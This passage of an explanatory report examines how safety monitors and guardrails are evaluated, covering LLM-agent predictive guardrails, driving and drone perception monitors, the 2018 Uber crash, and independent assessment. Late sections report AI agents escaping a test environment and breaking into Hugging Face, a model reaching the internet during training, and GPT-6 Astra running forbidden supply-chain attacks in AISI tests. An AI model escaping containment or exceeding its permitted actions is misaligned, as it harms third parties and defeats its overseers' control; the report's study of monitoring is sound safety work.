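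Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated the value of a perfect substitute, a detector that recognises every failing attempt immediately. Stopping such an attempt saves the time that it would have taken to run out, up to a limit of 220 steps. But a false alarm throws away a good attempt and costs a reset and a new attempt. The detector breaks even when its false-alarm rate on good attempts is

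(failed attempts / successful attempts) × (saving per failure caught / extra cost per false alarm)

One of the two policies tested in the study failed in 66 of 481 attempts, so the first factor is 66/415, or about 0.16. If a false alarm did five times as much harm as catching a failure prevented, the break-even rate would be about 3.2%. The study's own estimates for its ideal detector range from 2.0% to 3.3%.

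The researchers had set their monitors to a target false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, even a monitor that detected every failure would have added more work than it saved. One monitor, which raises an alarm when the arm has stopped making progress, added 0.08 resets per completed task. By this calculation, a developer should reduce false alarms before trying to catch more failures. The priority would be different if the failures injured people, because preventing one would then be worth far more than 220 steps.

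### Three levels of prediction

Zhao and colleagues combined removal, replacement and corruption in one study of predictive guardrails. They compared three arrangements:

- **No prediction:** the agent acts on its own judgment.
- **Optional advice:** the agent can ask the predictor about an action, then do as it likes.
- **Enforced checking:** a gate checks proposed actions against the prediction and sends any action it blocks back to the agent for revision.

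Zhao and colleagues used the same language model as both agent and predictor, and repeated the comparison with four models. The abstract refers to seven policy models, but seven is the number of predictors in a separate part of the study.

The first environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital workflows with rules about permissions and private information. It gives three scores out of 100. Safety adherence drops when the agent breaks a rule, task completion includes partial credit for unfinished work, and action validity measures how well the agent used its tools. The table shows adherence, then completion.

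| Agent | No prediction | Optional advice | Enforced checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 / 83.63 | 73.40 / 84.42 | 85.10 / 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 / 88.07 | 70.12 / 88.21 | 72.20 / 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 / 85.69 | 62.54 / 84.22 | 74.50 / 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 / 89.81 | 75.12 / 83.31 | 78.29 / 85.15 |

Enforced checking produced the highest adherence in all four agents, though GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less of their work. Enforced checking used about six times as many tokens as running without predictions. Optional advice lowered adherence for two agents and raised it for the other two. The agents asked for advice in only 25% to 47% of the workflows. They usually changed their next action after receiving advice, but few of these changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

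Zhao and colleagues give no measure of uncertainty, but they report three separate scores for the Qwen agent without predictions, ranging from 76.81 to 78.79. A gain of two or three points, such as Gemini's, could therefore be noise, while Qwen's gain of 8.3 points is less likely to be.

The benefit did not carry over to IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. Under enforced checking, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe fell slightly for Qwen and GPT-5.6-Terra, and from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM. Only Gemini's share rose, from 20.4% (32 of 157 runs) to 33.0% (31 of 94). Its number of confirmed safe successes hardly changed, so the apparent improvement may depend on which runs Zhao and colleagues were able to score.

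The household results also give an idea of the noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice in these tasks, so no prediction could have influenced it, but its rate of confirmed safe success was 22.0% when advice was available and 27.5% when it was not, a difference of 5.5 points.

Each model in the table acted on its own predictions, so the results do not separate the effect of changing the policy from that of changing the predictor. A further test kept Qwen as the agent and changed only the predictor. In HarnessAudit, enforced checking raised Qwen's adherence by 8.3 points with its own predictions, 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and 2.7 with Gemini's. Gemini also gained 2.7 points with its own predictions. This suggests that the gain depends more on the predictor than on the agent, but it is only one matched pair, and both 2.7-point gains are small enough to be noise.

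### Testing the predictions without the agent

In the second part of the study, Zhao and colleagues tested seven predictors on recorded runs, so the agent's response could not affect the results. Each predictor saw a run up to a certain point, along with the next proposed action, and had to predict whether that action, or a specific later one, would break a rule. The later action was up to five actions after the proposed one in HarnessAudit, and up to two in IS-Bench.

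Some predictors received the rules for the task, while others received rules extracted from other runs or, in IS-Bench, only general safety guidance. The predictors judged the later action either directly or after predicting each step in between.

Accuracy was often high while recall of the risky actions was weak, because most recorded actions were safe. Recall often fell further when the predictor had to predict beyond the next action, even where accuracy barely changed. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, had fairly steady recall when it judged later actions directly.

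Choosing a predictor by accuracy can mean choosing the one that misses more danger. When Qwen3.5-27B was given the full rules and predicted five actions ahead, step-by-step prediction had higher accuracy but lower recall than direct prediction.

The scoring may somewhat understate how well long-range prediction works in practice. In one example, an agent inspects a report, drafts a summary, publishes it with personal information and then acknowledges the result. Only the third action counts as risky. A predictor that placed the privacy breach one action later would be scored with one miss and one false alarm. Its warning would still have been useful, because whether a guardrail should block an action now depends more on whether harm lies ahead than on the exact step at which it occurs.

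### Corrupting the explanation and leaving the gate alone

In the third part, Zhao and colleagues altered the predictor's feedback during enforced checking. They claim among their main results, again for Qwen in HarnessAudit, that safety gains can persist when the predictions are corrupted. The interpretation of this result depends on which part of the prediction they corrupted.

The predictor's output has two uses. The gate uses the risk judgment to decide whether to allow an action, and the agent uses the explanation to revise an action that the gate has blocked. According to the paper's appendix, four of the five corruptions leave the risk judgment as it was:

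- **Empty** removes the explanation, the relevant rules, the suggested actions and the numerical risk score.
- **Irrelevant** also removes the rules, suggestions and score, and replaces the explanation with text about something else.
- **Filler** does the same with uninformative text of about the original length.
- **Corrupt** garbles key words but leaves the score in place.

Only the fifth, Full Inversion, reverses the risk judgment. It also moves the score across the gate's threshold and changes the explanation to match. A sixth condition, which is not a corruption, runs the proposed action in a sandbox (a separate copy of the environment) and reports what happened.

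| Feedback to Qwen | Risk judgment used by the gate | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | Original | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant | Original | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Full Inversion | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox | Based on the trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

With irrelevant explanations, adherence was 3.46 points higher than with normal feedback. Zhao and colleagues take this kind of result as evidence that agents do not faithfully use the content of predictions. But the gate still had the original judgment, so it could keep blocking actions the predictor considered dangerous. The paper does not explain how the gate decides when the score is missing, but it presumably uses the remaining judgment. The result shows that the safety gain did not require a meaningful explanation, though the gain might still depend on a correct risk judgment.

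The fall in task completion, from 82.4 to 71.9, suggests that the agent had been using the explanations. An agent that is told why the gate blocked its report can remove the personal information and try again, but one that receives a sentence about folders has to guess. An agent that completes less work also has fewer opportunities to break a rule, which may explain the slightly higher adherence. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that agents were safer and did better at their tasks when given a guardrail's full output rather than less detailed feedback.

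Full Inversion did change the gate's decisions, and adherence still rose to 90.1. But the reversed gate blocks whatever the predictor labels safe, which is most of what an agent needs to do, so completion fell to 13.7. Under the same condition, Gemini scored a perfect 100 on adherence and 4.7 on completion. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so these scores show a weakness in the adherence measure and provide little evidence about how agents use predictions.

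When the explanation was empty, irrelevant or garbled, GLM's adherence rose and its completion fell, as with Qwen. Gemini's adherence and completion both fell in all three conditions, so at least one agent seems to have been safer because it could read the explanation.

The sandbox is the study's nearest equivalent to a perfect substitute, and its results are also mixed. For Qwen and GLM, adherence was within a point of the normal result. For Gemini it rose from 72.2 to 82.4, which suggests that poor predictions had been lowering that agent's adherence. The sandbox checks only one action at a time, so it can miss an action that causes no harm until later in the task.

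Zhao and colleagues also describe runs in which agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to go ahead. In another run, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, partly because pouring was the point of the task. The gate let the action through, and the run failed its safety check. The fault lay in the second risk estimate, since the agent had tried to follow the advice.

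A clearer experiment would change the judgment and the explanation separately. One condition could give the gate the original judgment and the agent a false explanation, and another could do the reverse. The experiment would also need a control gate that blocks actions at random, as often as the real one does. If the random gate matched Qwen's adherence of 85.1 with similar task completion, the predictor's ability to identify dangerous actions would have added nothing to the effect of the interruptions.

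## When an accurate component does not make the system safer

An audit can show that a risk estimator misses few dangers, but an accurate estimator doesn't guarantee that the robot won't hit a pedestrian. Because pedestrians care about whether they are hit, there is a strong case that end-to-end evaluation is the most important test.

### The case for judging the whole system

In the previous section's example, robot B caused one harm per 1,000 trips even with a perfect estimator, because it failed to brake in time after one alarm in ten. Those harms would appear in a count of injuries but not in an audit of the estimator.

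An audit also counts labelled errors, such as "the detector missed an object", rather than injuries, and most of these errors hurt nobody. Ferreira and colleagues note that mistaking a tree for a street lamp might not change a car's behaviour, whereas missing a pedestrian crossing the road can be fatal. They also cite a comparison in which simulated driving revealed several safety violations that offline tests had not.

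*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) scored several monitors of a car's object detector in two ways. The first test measured whether a monitor raised an alarm when the detector missed any object. The second counted only misses that could make the car run into a stopped vehicle ahead. The detector missed an object in over 40% of the images, but the miss was hazardous in only about 0.5%.

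Salvi and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm on 3.2% of the images. Slightly more than half of these alarms coincided with a missed object, but none coincided with a hazardous miss. The published rates imply only about a dozen hazardous images, so the monitor might still catch as many as one hazardous miss in five. Even so, its results on the first test were no evidence that it could prevent a crash.

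The fallback can also do harm when there was no danger to begin with. Ferreira and colleagues note that handing control to a human driver can be hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. The harm-rate formula has so far left out needless stops. Let a be the share of harmless trips on which a false alarm stops the robot, and let g be the chance that such a stop hurts someone, for instance a cyclist riding close behind. The formula becomes

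H = p × [m + (1 − m) × f] + (1 − p) × a × g

Suppose robot B stops needlessly on 20% of harmless trips, and one needless stop in 500 hurts someone. These stops raise its harm rate from 1.45 to about 1.85 per 1,000 trips. The developers then lower the alarm threshold, which cuts the miss rate from 5% to 2% but doubles false alarms. Missed dangers and failed stops now cause 1.18 harms per 1,000 trips and needless stops cause 0.79, for a total of about 1.97, so the robot hurts more people even though its estimator catches more dangers.

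### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of what a monitor does for the system around it. They use two kinds of return. The safety return S adds up scores for how safe the system is at each later moment, and the mission return M adds up scores for its progress with the task. The three measures are averages over the situations in which the system will operate:

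Safety Gain = average of (S with the monitor − S without it)

Residual Hazard = average of (S with perfect perception − S with the monitor)

Availability Cost = average of (M without the monitor − M with it)

Safety Gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and it is negative if the monitor makes the system more dangerous. Residual Hazard is what remains, and Availability Cost is the loss in task performance. In the sum of the first two, "S with the monitor" cancels out:

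Safety Gain + Residual Hazard = average of (S with perfect perception − S without the monitor)

The right-hand side is the hazard of the unmonitored system. It does not depend on the monitor, which only determines how much of that hazard is removed and how much remains.

For robot B, the estimator prevents 8.55 harms per 1,000 trips, and a perfect estimator would prevent another 0.45. If we treat the perfect estimator as perfect perception, the gain and the residual add up to 9 harms, but the robot causes 10 without an estimator, and the remaining one is due to the brakes. Guerin and colleagues assume that a system with perfect perception always acts safely, so Residual Hazard doesn't include failures of planning and braking. A tester should therefore report the total harm as well.

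To calculate the measures, the tester has to choose how to score S and M. Testers often treat the monitor as an error detector. S is then 0 if the perception system makes an error and the monitor raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise. M is 0 if the monitor raises an alarm when there is no error, and 1 otherwise. With these scores, Safety Gain divided by the share of errors is the monitor's recall, and Residual Hazard divided by the same share is its miss rate. Availability Cost divided by the share of correct outputs is the false-alarm rate.

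The identity is a quick check on published results, because all monitors of the same detector on the same images should give the same sum. Salvi and colleagues use these measures, but their sums for missed objects range from 0.396 to 0.475. They may have divided by different numbers of images, so small differences between their monitors mean little.

With this scoring, Safety Gain plus Availability Cost is the share of images that trigger an alarm. For one of Salvi and colleagues' monitors, a neural network, this share was 8% in the first test and 77% in the second, so the two tests can't have used the same monitor with the same threshold. The stricter definition of a hazard therefore can't be the only reason its Availability Cost rose from 0.05 to 0.77.

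### One monitor scored in two ways

Guerin and colleagues tested a pedestrian-detection monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the test, a car drives along a city road and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if its object detector finds a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. The monitor stops the car if the contrast of the camera image is too low, or if the detected objects behave implausibly, for example by suddenly appearing in front of the car.

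The researchers ran this scene 53 times, for 220 frames each, with twelve kinds of image fault, including smoke, sun flare and missing patches. They then scored the monitor on how well it detected errors and on how it affected accidents and driving time.

| Scoring | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and lost driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

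The monitor looks good as an error detector. The object detector made an error in 24.7% of the frames, and the monitor caught 76% of these errors. It raised a false alarm in about 9% of the frames without errors.

The second row is much less favourable. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented four of those eight accidents, so the share it would prevent in the long run could be from about 16% to 84%. The evidence that it greatly reduced driving time is much stronger.

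The Availability Cost is so high because the car never restarts after an emergency stop, which means one false alarm ends the drive. If each correct frame had an independent 9% chance of a false alarm, the car would stop after about 11 frames on average. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, since one smoky frame usually follows another, and this would let some runs last longer.

The 0.800 also depends on the simulation's assumptions. A car that could drive on after a brief check would lose less time, and most drives don't involve damaged images. The simulated car also stops from one frame to the next, which makes the monitor look better at preventing accidents than it would be with real brakes. A tester therefore has to justify the assumptions of a system test, just as an auditor has to justify the labels.

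An alarm can also be wrong about the detector and still prevent an accident. A real pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars appears suddenly, much like a false detection. If the monitor flags the detection as an error and stops the car, the alarm counts as false in the error-detector score even though it kept the pedestrian safe.

### When rejecting a safe landing site creates danger

Guerin and colleagues also tested a drone that has lost track of its position and must land in a city. The drone photographs the ground, and a neural network labels each part of a low-resolution copy as road, building, vegetation and so on. The drone lists circular sites that appear free of roads and buildings. A monitor re-examines these sites at full resolution and rejects any that contain a road or building. The drone lands at the least hazardous remaining site. If none remain, it stops its motors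 and opens a parachute where it is.

The test used 70 aerial images, each in its original form and in five degraded versions. When scored on individual sites, the monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.805 and a Residual Hazard of 0.195. These add up to 1, so they are presumably shares of the unsafe sites, which would mean the monitor caught about 80% of them. When scored on the site where the drone landed, the monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.108 and a Residual Hazard of 0.212. By this measure, it removed only about a third of the hazard.

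The site-by-site score ignores false alarms, even though a false alarm can rule out the only safe place to land rather than just delay the drone. If the only safe site nearby is a meadow and the monitor mistakes a footpath in it for a road, the drone comes down by parachute, perhaps onto a busy street. Guerin and colleagues point out that Safety Gain can be negative when the monitor rejects good sites.

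The harm from a false alarm depends on how many safe landing sites are nearby. If the monitor wrongly rejects 10% of safe sites, independently of each other, a drone with five safe sites nearby will have all of them rejected once in 100,000 landings on average, while a drone with only one will have it rejected once in ten. The monitor is equally accurate in both places, so an audit of its accuracy would not show the difference.

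### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the three measures to a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested three monitors, separately and together:

- a position monitor, which checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the range for an approved approach
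- an image monitor, which checks whether brightness, saturation and two other properties of the image are typical of the training images
- a network monitor, which checks whether the network's internal activations resemble those for correct detections

The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network made an error on 20.2% of them, by a fairly strict standard of accuracy. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the Safety Gain to expect from rejecting the same number of images at random.

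| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Network | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the monitors rejected 41% of all images, at an Availability Cost of about 0.3, and only about a quarter of those rejections were justified. They caught 48% of the images with errors, compared with the 41% they would have caught by rejecting the same number of images at random. The position and image monitors did barely better than chance, while the network monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would.

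The position monitor is meant to keep the system within its approved conditions. If the aircraft is outside them, the monitor should reject the image even if the network finds the runway, but the score still penalizes that rejection.

Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems. When they tested deliberately damaged images, the image monitor rejected 99.8% of those with the mildest random noise, although the network was right on 68% of them. An audit that measured only how well the monitor recognises damaged images would have rated it almost perfect. Dario and colleagues consider such high rejection rates acceptable because damage of this kind is rare in practice.

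All of these scores are for single images rather than whole landings. An aircraft takes many images during an approach, so losing one may not matter, but losing thirty in a row might force the pilot to abandon the landing. A tester would have to simulate complete approaches to measure how lost images affect landings.

### The Uber accident of 18 March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*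 (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
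| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds and gradual slowing begins |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her from then on, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an object newly classified as unknown as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. As a result, it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car, although she had been walking across the road the whole time.

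When the system finally recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and told the NTSB that it was meant to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. However, the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

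After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision by decelerating at no more than 7 m/s², with the deceleration increasing by at most 5 m/s² each second. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the effect of earlier braking, ignoring any lag in the brakes. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour. With the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would have hit at about 35 miles per hour, so removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference.

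At 2.6 seconds, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the same limits. A correct prediction of her path at that point would therefore have left enough time to avoid the collision. That prediction required a record of her earlier positions, but it did not depend on whether the system classified her as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could not help because they were designed to switch off while Uber's system was driving. According to Streetsblog, Uber confirmed that it had disabled the automatic braking because the feature was incompatible with Uber's system. The NTSB found that disabling these functions without fully replacing them removed a layer of protection.

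The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators as contributing causes. Uber relied on the operator as the fallback but had no adequate way to make sure she was ready to act.

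Classification and path prediction both failed in this accident, so it is not an example of a flawless component in a bad system. But an audit of detection alone would have counted the woman as detected more than five seconds before the collision. As in the Cruise accident, the harm came from what the software did after the detection. An audit of the emergency detector would have found that the alarm came late, but it would have missed the one-second delay that followed and the distracted operator.

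After the accident, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changes, and brakes even when it can no longer avoid a collision. Uber also kept the Volvo's own emergency braking available and put a second operator back in its test cars. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). As with Cruise's update, this is the company's own claim about one known accident.

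### Systems without a separate safety part

An end-to-end driving network, which goes straight from sensor data to a plan, may have no identifiable part that estimates danger. Anything it has learned about avoiding pedestrians may be spread across the same weights that keep it in its lane. On this view, there is no safety component to audit, so only the whole system can be tested.

This is true of the network on its own, but developers can attach a risk estimator and test the estimator, as Xiong and colleagues did with RiskMonitor. Ferreira and colleagues describe two other examples. Stocco and colleagues ran an end-to-end driving network through the same simulated scenarios with and without a monitor. This showed which accidents the monitor prevented and when it intervened unnecessarily. Cofer and colleagues combined four monitors for a network that steers an aircraft on the ground. In their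 tests, the monitors kept the aircraft on the runway every time the network would have steered it off.

Guerin and colleagues' measures also work for such systems, because they compare what happens with and without the monitor and don't require access to the network's reasoning. But the results apply only to one combination of network and operating conditions. Guerin and colleagues warn that the same kind of monitor may perform differently with another model or in another application.

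Auditing an attached estimator also tells a tester little about how well the network itself detects danger. If the estimator is accurate but has no control over the brakes, the car is as dangerous as it was before. The objection therefore still holds for a network with no attached monitor. A tester can put that network through dangerous situations and count the collisions, but cannot measure an alarm's miss rate because the network has no alarm.

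### Which test answers which question

The right test depends on the decision that someone has to make. For the delivery robot, the main questions divide as follows:

| Question | Evidence needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the estimator miss a danger, and are its probabilities right? | Component audit | The harm rate also depends on how often danger arises and whether the fallback works |
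| Does the robot hurt fewer people than the couriers it replaces? | System test | Injuries can come from any part of the robot, and from dangers that nobody thought to label |
| Does stopping after an alarm cause harm? | System test with deliberately triggered alarms | The answer depends on the brakes, the street and the people nearby |
| Where should the alarm threshold be? | Both | The audit gives the number of misses and false alarms at each threshold, and the system test gives the harm that each causes |
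| May the robot drive past the school? | Both | The city needs the miss rate for dangers near the school and proof that the fallback works there |
| Is an update safe? | Both | The update may change the estimator's accuracy, the dangers that the robot meets, or its response to an alarm |

The city also needs an estimate of how often danger arises on the school route, which neither test of the robot can fully provide.

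If the estimator does well in the audit but the robot still hurts people, the developers should check what happens after an alarm and whether the audit's labels match the dangers on the street. If the estimator does badly but the robot has hurt nobody, the city should find out why before allowing the robot near the school.

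## Who assesses the component and with what access

The developers of a safety component can run every test described so far, and they usually know its weaknesses better than anyone. But they also choose the test cases, the threshold and the results to publish, and each of these choices can make the component look better than it is.

### When builders test their own work

Suppose the delivery robot's developers have 19 dangerous test cases and set the alarm threshold at the lowest score among them. Their measured miss rate is then zero, however bad the estimator is. If the next dangerous case comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below the threshold. Even an estimator that gave random scores would pass this test, but it would raise false alarms in about 95% of safe situations.

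Picking the best of several versions has a similar effect. Suppose the developers train 20 versions of the estimator, each with a true miss rate of 20%, and test them all on the same 50 dangerous cases. If their errors are independent, the best version will miss about five cases on average, so the developers will report a miss rate of about 10%. The effect is smaller in practice because versions of the same network tend to fail on the same cases. In both examples, a fresh set of cases would reveal the true rate.

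Developers also tend to test for the hazards they had in mind when they designed the component. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity to an expanded version of its monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is a useful check, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it ran it.

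A second incident in September is better evidence because nobody chose it as a test. A model in training reached the internet, and the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes. But one success is weak evidence about the miss rate, and the count cannot include incidents that no one noticed.

Finally, developers may not report failed tests. An inadequate estimator that gets several attempts may eventually pass by luck, so readers need to know how many tests the developer started and how each relates to training. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. OpenAI also added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

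### What an outside assessor needs

An outsider who receives only the developer's summary can check the arithmetic but not the component. A proper audit requires five kinds of access:

| Access | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The component's raw scores, not just its alarms | Checking calibration and calculating the miss rate at any threshold |
| Logs of proposed and executed actions | Counting interventions and finding out what the component prevented |
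| Cases that the developers have not seen | Measuring misses without the benefit of tuning |
| The ability to switch the component off | Comparing harm with and without it, as in the removal tests |
| Freedom to publish | Reporting failures, and naming the questions that the assessor could not answer |

Most of the assessment does not require the network's weights or source code. An operator could give the city a sealed copy of the risk estimator that takes in sensor data and returns scores, and the city could run its own cases through it. Access to the logs is harder to arrange, because they may show the faces and addresses of the robot's customers.

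Switching off a safety component can itself be dangerous, so the assessor needs a secure place to do it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. As a trusted testing partner, AISI can disable the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this behaviour. On 28 July, during a test with the classifiers off and the internet available, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the testing systems through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI has since changed the security of its tests.

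### Independence in engineering standards

Engineers in older safety-critical industries have long treated an assessor's independence as a matter of degree. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, distinguishes between an independent person, department and organisation. The required degree of independence rises with the severity of the possible consequences and with the safety integrity level, which rates how reliable a safety function has to be on a scale from 1 to 4. At level 4, the assessor should come from an independent organisation.

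ISO 26262 applies similar principles to road vehicles. Its strictest grade of independence requires the assessor to be separate from the developers in management, resources and authority over the release. An assessor from another department of the same company could qualify.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case and calls for independent assessment of it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case concerns a system in a particular context. UL 4600 is therefore mainly a standard for whole systems, although the safety case has to cover the parts on which the system's safety depends.

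ISO/PAS 8800 deals more directly with the machine-learned parts of road vehicles. It covers their safety requirements, the data used to train and test them, the evidence that they meet the requirements, and monitoring after release.

Researchers at the University of York developed a method for arguing the safety of one learned component, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages:

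1. Define the component's role in the system and the conditions in which it will operate.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
3. Specify and collect the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the model against its requirements.
6. Integrate the model into the system and test it there.

Each stage of AMLAS produces evidence for part of the safety case. Under AMLAS, the developers do not see the verification data, because they might otherwise fix the particular cases in it rather than the underlying weakness.

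The second stage connects an audit to the harm that people care about. Rearranging the harm-rate formula, without needless stops, gives the highest miss rate that a system can tolerate:

m = (H/p − f) / (1 − f)

For robot B, p is 1% and f is 10%. If the city accepts at most 1.2 harms per 1,000 trips, the miss rate must not exceed (0.12 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 2.2%. To support that bound with 95% confidence, the component would have to handle 134 dangerous cases without a miss. If the city accepts only 0.9 harms, the result is negative, so no estimator is good enough until the developers improve the brakes.

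### AISI's tests of models without their safeguards

Assessors of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have only recently begun to separate models from their safeguards in this way. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation with the cyber classifiers off, to see whether it would attack software that its instructions had put off limits. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

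Both nonzero percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If each model had 48 runs, GPT-5.5 could still have a true attack rate of up to about 6% despite making no attacks in them.

AISI measured the equivalent of how often the delivery robot's policy creates danger, not how often its safety component misses that danger. If the classifiers missed 5% of these attacks, a figure invented for illustration, Astra would complete an attack in about 1.5% of runs and Sol in about 0.3%. A test with the classifiers off cannot measure the real miss rate. AISI would have to repeat the runs with the classifiers on, or test the classifiers on labelled examples.

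The rates also apply only to AISI's scenarios. According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this reply as approval.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a newer test, again run with the safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had automated protection but no staff or AI system responding to the intrusion, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

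OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. The reply is relevant to the risk from the public product, but it doesn't show how well those safeguards work. If someone finds a way around them, AISI's result is the better guide.

### Safety cases for training

In September 2026 OpenAI called for companies to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as "aspirational" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

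The guidelines cover alignment training (teaching a model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some details, including tamper-proof records of what agents did and a live monitoring system with high recall. The guidelines apply to training but not to deployment of the finished model.

Most of these requirements apply to a company's procedures, but high recall applies to a component, and an outsider with labelled cases could check it. Unless the requirement specifies a minimum recall and how to measure it, though, a company could claim high recall for almost any monitor.

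The reviewers would come from inside the company. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including a head of research and the heads of safety and science, should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run. Managers responsible for the run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but someone responsible for a training run is not independent of it by the standards of ISO 26262.

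OpenAI applies a similar approach beyond training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says it evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage of development and requires a safety review before moving to the next. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They assess Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management.

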